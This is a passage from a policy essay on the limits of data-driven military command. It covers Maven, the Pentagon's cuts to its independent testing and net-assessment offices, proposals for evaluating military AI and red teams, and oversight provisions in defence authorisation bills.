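| Maintenance | Thousands | Soon and clear | Small |
| Target recognition | Thousands | Clear, if somebody checks | Can hide or disguise targets |
| Campaign assessment | Few | Late and ambiguous | Large |
| Decision to go to war | Very few | Years later and disputed | Large |

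Maintenance is the task best suited to formulas. An air force with hundreds of similar helicopters can record each gearbox's vibration, and its mechanics can open the gearbox to check for wear. Everyone agrees that the gearbox should not fail in flight. An experienced mechanic may hear a problem that the sensors miss, but if the records show that the formula catches more faults than mechanics do, the squadron should usually follow the formula.

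People and software can both recognise targets well, as long as the enemy's disguises don't change too quickly. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of professions that put photo interpreters among the experts and intelligence analysts among the poor performers. That makes sense, since a photograph stays still and somebody can often check what was in it. Software also doesn't get tired after many hours of drone video, but people still need to check its results wherever conditions differ from its training data.

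Campaign assessment is much less suitable. An officer on a one-year posting often leaves before the results are clear, so he learns less from experience than it seems, and can even learn the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would get typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, a commander who keeps raiding a village because he suspects it of helping insurgents may turn the villagers hostile, and then take their hostility as confirmation.

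In *Measuring War*, published in War on the Rocks, DeWees proposes a better measure. After each military action, assessors would estimate how much less likely the enemy's leaders had become to rely on force, and AI would learn which actions had that effect. He wants to average several independent estimates to reduce optimism. But the AI would still be learning from estimates rather than known results. Averaging removes individual errors but not shared ones, so it would not have helped Israeli intelligence if nearly all the assessors believed that Hamas wanted quiet.

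### Enemies, rare events and disputed aims

Kahneman and Klein class warfare with poker as an uncertain activity in which good moves reliably improve the odds. This seems right for a commander who has fought many similar engagements. Deciding whether to start a war is more like the long-term political forecasting that Tetlock studied. Three features of that decision make both formulas and experience less reliable.

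Numbers can be a poor guide when an enemy can change methods. Blackett's advice to use larger convoys worked because U-boat captains usually slipped inside a convoy and attacked ships at close range. In September 1940 the Admiralty's analysts had noticed that U-boats could instead stay about 8,000 yards from the convoy's centre, without having to get past the escorts, and fire torpedoes at the whole mass of ships. Seen from the side, a convoy four times as large has its ships packed twice as densely along the horizon, so a torpedo is twice as likely to hit one.

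Lloyd and colleagues tested this tactic with a computer simulation of SC107, a convoy of 42 ships that the Germans attacked in November 1942. The simulated U-boats sank 1.81 ships for each boat present, about 70 per cent more than the 1.07 sunk in the real battle. This suggests that the case for large convoys was less secure than the loss records implied, though it does not prove that real crews could have coordinated such an attack. The tactic would have made escort commanders' experience out of date as well as the statistics.

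Germany never made the change. Lloyd and colleagues blame its lack of operational research, Admiral Karl Dönitz's insistence on commanding from shore, and a culture that celebrated captains for the number of ships they personally sank. Some captains fired several torpedoes at one ship to be sure of adding it to their score. Rewarding captains for their individual counts may therefore have helped keep the U-boat force from adopting a better tactic.

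Success rates are hard to estimate for rare events, even when the enemy does not adapt. Suppose a government finds ten past air campaigns like the one it is planning, and six achieved their aims. Even if those ten were a random sample of otherwise identical campaigns, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent. If target-recognition software gets 600 out of 1,000 pictures right, the range is only 57 to 63 per cent. A general who has taken part in three wars has even fewer cases to judge from than the government does.

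People also disagree about what a war is for, so there is no agreed result for a formula to predict or an expert to learn from. Officials who cared mainly about Iran's missiles could count the 2026 war as a success, while those who cared about shipping could count it as a failure. The two groups would have drawn opposite lessons, and a model based on either lesson would have reflected that group's aims.

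The evidence suggests that generals and politicians don't predict wars well, so the case for keeping strategic decisions in human hands has to rest on other grounds. Deciding which outcomes are worth the lives and money they would take requires judgement rather than prediction. People still have to make that decision, and voters can hold a president responsible for it. A leader who knows how poor everyone's forecasts are also has good reason to prefer a plan that would be survivable if the forecast is wrong.

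### Today's case for data-driven command

Current advocates can point to real successes. In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) urge the armed forces to seek "analytic superiority", by which they mean collecting data, building models and using them better than an enemy does, while stopping the enemy from doing the same. Grossman is a data scientist at the University of Chicago, and Goldman is a strategist at the National Security Agency.

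One example is the "Tizzy angle", a rule that British controllers used to direct fighters towards German bombers. A controller drew a line from the fighter to the bomber and sent the fighter off at the same angle to that line as the bomber's course, so that the two would meet if they flew at equal speeds. The interception rate rose to about 90 per cent when the bomber's altitude was known, and controllers set the course several minutes sooner. More recently, in Ukraine, Russian jamming cut the radio link between drones and their operators. Ukrainian engineers added software that locks on to a target in the camera's picture and steers the drone for the last part of the flight.

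In both cases success was easy to judge, because the fighter either found the bomber or didn't, and the drone either hit the tank or missed. Grossman and Goldman's example from Iraq is harder to judge. In 2007 the National Security Agency began combining intercepted signals, satellite images and reports from raids in Iraq, which cut the wait for information from days or weeks to hours or minutes. Faster information probably saved soldiers from roadside bombs, but they do not say how many, or whether it changed the course of the war. They also call the shortage of good data about warfighting a fundamental limit, and warn that an enemy can attack every stage of the process.

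Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025), in *Modernizing Military Decision-Making*, make a case about decisions higher up the chain of command. All three worked at US European Command when they wrote it. They complain that the Pentagon has spent years speeding up strikes and neglected harder decisions, such as when to commit a reserve force or evacuate civilians. Their headquarters used Maven to combine more than 150 live sources of data, so staff no longer had to piece together the situation from emails and slides.

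They also turned the decision support matrix, a traditional planning tool, into software. A matrix lists the conditions for a decision in advance. For example, if enemy ships gather at a port and airborne troops move to their airfields, the commander considers sending reinforcements. Staff officers used to track these conditions by hand in PowerPoint, but the software updates them as new reports arrive. Quinn and colleagues say automating such work could save hundreds of hours a week. They don't compare decisions made with and without the software, and their own command was running the project they describe.

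Even so, the matrix could help with strategy in a way that a running total of targets cannot. Planners could enter a condition such as "if tankers have not returned to the strait within 30 days, reconsider the campaign", and the software would alert them however many launchers aircraft had destroyed. A commander would have to choose that condition before the war and be willing to act on it. The conditions that Quinn and colleagues describe concern troop movements, supplies and force readiness, and a commander could not tell from any of them that the war was failing.

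## What can keep these incentives in check?

A commander who sets a condition for reconsidering a campaign can drop it once it is met. The condition is more binding if someone else monitors it, and if that person's pay and budget do not depend on the result. American governments have created several offices and rules on this principle. Since 2025 the Pentagon has cut back one of the best-known offices and closed another, which shows how easily a defence secretary can remove a check.

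### Independent testing

The manager of a weapons programme wants to reach full production, which brings steady money and helps the manager's career. Congress therefore gave the final check to a new office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which it created in 1983 after scandals that included rifles jamming in Vietnam. The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, not to the service that wants the weapon.

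The services run operational tests with ordinary troops in conditions as close to combat as they can manage, while DOT&E approves the plans and judges the results. POGO, the Project on Government Oversight, explains that manufacturers may not take part, and that the troops must use weapons built to the final design. For many programmes, the Pentagon can buy only about 10 per cent of the planned number before Congress receives DOT&E's report. A bad report can make a weapon embarrassing to buy, but the defence secretary can still go ahead with the purchase.

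On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Most of that would have to come from contractors and other spending, since even 96 staff posts at $300,000 each would cost less than $30 million.

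In a critical letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of both armed services committees set out what had changed.

| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The Washington Times (2025) counted only 82 civilians working there before the cut, so many of the 126 posts may have been vacant. Even by that count, each remaining civilian has nearly twice as many programmes to watch.

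GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that staff had more work than they could handle and were overseeing weapons they knew little about. Halting a support contract had cut off access to test data for about two months. Staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Those staff had an interest in a larger office, but GAO itself concluded that the office had lost capacity.

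The word "non-statutory" in Hegseth's order matters because the law does not explicitly require DOT&E to oversee the Pentagon's fast-track programmes. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programmes. Its staff worried that the services might choose the fast track to avoid testing, which would let managers bypass the check Congress designed for them.

Congress has also had trouble finding out what the cuts did. It gave DOT&E 60 days to report on their effects, but the office had not done so by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By the end of July, DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Vincent reported that experts made a similar complaint about the Pentagon's renamed AI office and urged it to publish as much as it used to.

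### Testing decisions made with AI

An operational test can establish whether Maven works for ordinary officers, but even if it does, they could use it to choose targets whose destruction would do nothing to end a war. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* proposes a wider kind of test. It counts 54 studies from 2022 that set standard tests for language models, and 8,208 from 2025. Only about 2 per cent concerned defence, and most of those covered cyberattacks or biological threats.

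One proposal is a shared collection of military tests called the Defense Benchmarking Suite. Evaluators would run "uplift studies", in which staffs do the same task with and without AI, and wargames with poor communications and a deceptive enemy. They would judge a model as they would a junior staff officer, by whether it correctly interprets the commander's intent and handles ambiguity. The researchers proposing the suite have already tested language models on real-world crisis scenarios to measure how readily they recommend escalation.

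Uplift studies would require a project manager to show more than a high number of users. But the researchers list time saved among their measures, and because it is much easier to record than good judgement, it could crowd out the other measures. Evaluators could avoid this by planting problems that a careful staff should notice. Suppose 40 staffs plan the same campaign, 20 with AI and 20 without, and their orders contain two aims that the available forces cannot both achieve. If 14 of the staffs without AI raise the conflict with the commander and only 6 of those with AI do, the tool has probably made the planning worse, however polished the plans look.

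These tests could become targets too. If a score decides who wins a contract, companies will train their models on the published scenarios, so evaluators would have to keep some scenarios secret and write new ones regularly. The Pentagon has few people to do this. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that GAO found the office responsible for overseeing the Pentagon's responsible use of AI had filled only three of ten posts by February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that in May the Pentagon raised the number of advanced-AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators. A hurried certificate could do more harm than having no certificate, because West Point cadets put more trust in an adviser that was merely described as tested.

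### The Office of Net Assessment

No test of a weapon or a model can establish whether the Pentagon is preparing for the right war. For half a century, the Pentagon funded a small Office of Net Assessment to think about that question. According to CNAS (2025), the office's task was to give the defence secretary independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, covering trends, each side's advantages and future problems. Andrew Marshall, an economist from RAND, ran the office from its foundation in 1973 until 2015.

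Enthoven's analysts had judged bombers by what they could destroy for the money, but Marshall also asked how Soviet leaders would react. They feared air attack and had an enormous border to defend, so they kept spending heavily on radars, fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. An American bomber could therefore be worth its price even if it never flew in combat, because money the Soviet Union spent on air defence could not go to offensive weapons. This argument depended on a judgement about Soviet leaders that could have been wrong, but analysts who only counted targets would not have considered the Soviet reaction at all.

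Having no product to sell and no need to show results every year protected the office from the pressures of procurement, but also made its value hard to prove. The New York Times (2025) reported that it took on high-risk research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to do, sometimes without tangible or immediate results. Some studies went to only one or two readers. The office existed throughout the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it missed the problems in those wars or leaders ignored its advice.

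Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed on 13 March 2025, with its staff reassigned and its contracts cancelled, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). Republicans had accused it of funding work outside its mission, and Senator Chuck Grassley welcomed a saving of more than $20 million a year, Fox News reported. An office that works in secret can waste money for a long time before anyone notices, so the complaint deserves an answer. But the sum is small for the Pentagon, which asked for 75 times as much to expand Maven in fiscal 2027.

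RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025) argues that closing the office moves the Pentagon's attention to short-term priorities. The Dupuy Institute, a research group that had worked for the office, says in *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025) that Hegseth wanted a replacement within 30 days. Bertuca's *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025) reports that a spokesman promised to rebuild it "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities". Alignment could mean just studying China before less urgent subjects. It would be a problem if the new analysts could not tell the secretary that the priorities were mistaken, or if they lost their budget for doing so.

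### Assessments that keep the explanation

Connable proposes an alternative to adding up figures from every district, which he calls contextual assessment. It starts with the officers who know each area. A battalion commander writes a short account of what is happening there and why, using numbers where they help. The brigade commander writes a broader account and attaches the battalions' reports, and each higher headquarters does the same. A reader at the top can then trace a general claim back to the place it came from.

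If attacks in a district fell only because the police had fled, senior commanders would receive that explanation with the figure. Officers would also find it harder to change a rating from red to green before going home, because they would have to describe an improvement that their successors could check for.

Connable's method takes much more reading. If 60 battalions write three pages each, 15 brigades add three each, five regional commands add four each and the main headquarters adds ten, the monthly assessment runs to 255 pages. Most legislators would read only the last ten. Officers can also write misleading prose, as those who copied old storyboards did, and a language model can now produce a fluent account of a district that nobody has visited. The method lets readers check more of the evidence, but someone with time and authority still has to challenge it.

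The two writers from the Irregular Warfare Initiative would make assessments of partner forces more like experiments. Advisers would state in advance what they expect their help to change. If mentoring a supply battalion did not keep more vehicles running, the advisers would look for the cause, such as corruption in the supply chain or political interference in appointments. The writers also want headquarters to treat experienced advisers' written observations about leadership and morale as evidence, and to prefer signs of progress that a partner cannot stage.

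One proposal is to treat a disappointing result as a useful diagnosis rather than as the failure of the programme. That would make honest reporting safer for advisers, but it could also mean that no result would ever count as failure. An agreement made at the start could prevent this, for example by requiring the mentoring to end if vehicle availability has not risen by a stated amount and nobody can remove the cause of the shortfall.

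Some of these proposals would need the same caution. One is to ask whether a partner chooses American equipment over Chinese, as a sign of political alignment. Officials can easily count sales, but a government may buy American aircraft while doing little else that Washington wants.

### Mattis and effects-based operations

An armed force can also withdraw a method that gives less certainty than promised. US Joint Forces Command developed ideas and training for all the services. In August 2008 its head, General James Mattis, announced that it would "no longer use, sponsor or export" effects-based operations.

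Choosing the effect before the target is sensible, but Joint Forces Command had turned the idea into an elaborate procedure. Analysts described an enemy country as a set of connected systems, including its politics, economy, armed forces and infrastructure. They mapped the important people, places and things in each system and the links between them. Planners then looked for actions that would work through those links to produce the behaviour they wanted. Staffs measured the effects and adjusted the plan.

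Suppose planners want a president to negotiate. They predict that bombing a port will cut customs revenue, that lost revenue will leave a militia unpaid, that the militia will threaten the ruling party, that the party's financiers will press the president, and that the president will offer talks. If each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 33 per cent chance of working. A diagram of the chain would look just as precise if each step had a 30 per cent chance.

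Mattis argued that the method assumed an unachievable level of predictability and knowledge of the enemy. He thought it discounted human passion and will, encouraged headquarters to micromanage, and made commanders' orders confusing. He noted that analysts had partly blamed similar ideas for the Israeli army's poor performance against Hezbollah in 2006. He still accepted that the approach could help with targets such as a power grid, where engineers can work out what will happen if a substation fails.

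Air-power advocates replied that Mattis had condemned a good idea because his own command had overcomplicated it. David Deptula, an Air Force general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, had used the idea to save bombs. Planners did not need to demolish an air-defence centre if a smaller attack would make its crew stop working. Two Air Force officers, Paul Carpenter and William Andrews, defended the approach as "combat proven" in a 2009 article. Their best examples concern disabling equipment and organisations, which is close to the use that Mattis allowed. Those examples are weaker evidence that planners can predict how a government or society will react.

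Joint Forces Command had already had a warning in 2002, when it tested some of these ideas in Millennium Challenge, an exercise that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy, sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic surveillance, then sank 16 American ships in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do, and he stopped commanding the enemy force. They had a reason to continue, because thousands of troops were waiting to practise other parts of the exercise, but they also got to decide whether the most inconvenient result counted.

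Mattis's order removed a source of false precision and took little effort, but it did not change what politicians wanted or what promotion boards rewarded. Connable found that the command in Afghanistan kept adding up standard figures from every district, and the Air Force kept an effects-based approach in its own doctrine. The Pentagon abolished Joint Forces Command itself in 2011.

### Experts, red teams and contracts

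Education can prepare officers to question a number, but they also need to be able to do so without harming their careers. The AfPak Hands programme, which the Pentagon launched in 2009, tried to build expertise by teaching officers Afghan and Pakistani languages and sending them back to the region more than once, which directly addressed the problem of short postings. But funding the training did not change the career incentive, and many participants found that promotion boards preferred officers who had followed the usual path of commands at home and abroad.

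Protected posts can do more to check these incentives. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed permanent professorships for senior officers who teach at the Army War College. An officer who could stay there would have less need to please the next promotion board. But someone who stays at a college for many years may lose touch with how headquarters work.

Red teams, whose members argue the enemy's case or look for flaws in a plan, make dissent part of somebody's job. Israel set up a devil's advocate unit in its military intelligence after the surprise attack of 1973. The unit still existed when Hamas surprised the army in October 2023. Commanders can get used to objections from people whose job is to object. A red team would be harder to ignore if the commander had to answer its main objection in writing before approving a plan, and if an inspector outside the command kept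 the answer on file.

Contracts could change the procurement incentive by paying for evaluation from the start. In 2011 USAID set a goal of spending about 3 per cent of programme money on outside evaluation. The same share of a $20 million software licence would be $600,000, enough for a modest comparison of staffs with and without the product. The money would need its own budget line so that managers could not spend it on more licences. The vendor should not choose the evaluator, and it should have to hand over the software's records. GAO found performance measures in later Maven agreements, but such measures help only if the buyer can check whether they are met and refuse to renew the contract.

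### The cost of waiting

Each of these checks takes time, and soldiers may die while they wait for useful equipment. In February 2005, Marine commanders in western Iraq urgently asked for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not buy them in large numbers until 2007, when the defence secretary, Robert Gates, made them its top priority. If a rival adopts better targeting software first, the losses could be much larger.

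A test is worth waiting for if it would save more lives than would be lost during the delay. Suppose a tool would save ten soldiers a month and a test would take three months, so 30 soldiers would die during the wait. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the tool has a flaw that would kill 200 people, and the test would find it, the test would save 20 lives on average and officials should skip it. If the chance is 20 per cent, the test would save 40 lives on average and they should wait. But they may not know the chance of a flaw until somebody has done some testing.

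Testing equipment while factories are building it, as the Pentagon did with the armoured vehicles, may reduce the delay. Most of the vehicles' earlier delay had come from officials reluctant to pay for equipment suited only to the current war, not from testers. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers earlier and testing in repeated rounds, with regular comments from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

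Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* said that shrinking DOT&E could speed up new weapons but risked losing an independent check. Kane and Chaudhry doubt that being first matters most. They argue that military competition depends on how widely a force can use a technology, which requires its members to know where the technology fails.

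Independent offices can also come to share the interests of the people they check. Testers may hope to work for the companies whose weapons they test, and outside researchers may avoid conclusions that would lose them the next contract. Publishing the findings makes such bias easier to detect, which is one reason the missing DOT&E reports matter.

### What Congress has written into law

Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in law, so writing a check into law gives it some protection. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and the act for fiscal 2026 contains several relevant provisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) covers most of them. Legislators were still negotiating the 2027 act in December 2026.

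| Provision | Status |
|---|---|
| The defence secretary must request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties (section 904) | Law |
| A Pentagon team must set standards and testing procedures for AI models (section 1533) | Law |
| The secretary may not eliminate certain cyber red teams without certifying the decision to Congress (section 1507) | Law |
| Some money for CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan for connecting its forces, depends on a framework for measuring progress (section 1509) | Law |
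| Military AI must allow human supervision and keep records of how it selected targets | Senate committee draft, June 2026 |
| The Pentagon must keep a central record of AI failures and near misses | Senate committee draft, June 2026 |
| The Pentagon must assess whether AI is eroding essential military skills | Senate committee draft, June 2026 |

The record of target selection could have helped investigators establish what officers saw before the Minab strike. The senators would also make DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, responsible for checking that AI works against an enemy who adapts. But the administration had asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, only months after Congress told the administration to request enough money for it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

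POGO (2026) reported that the House passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate then failed to bring its own to the floor. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers released new texts on 8 December, which still differed. The 2025 cuts had eliminated the senior posts of DOT&E's deputy directors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on those deputy directors and on the availability of DOT&E's annual reports.

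The condition on CJADC2 money gives Congress an unusually direct way to influence Maven, because Feinberg made Maven central to that plan. Legislators could insist that "progress" include evidence of better decisions. If they accept a count of users instead, the Pentagon will have another reason to maximise that count.
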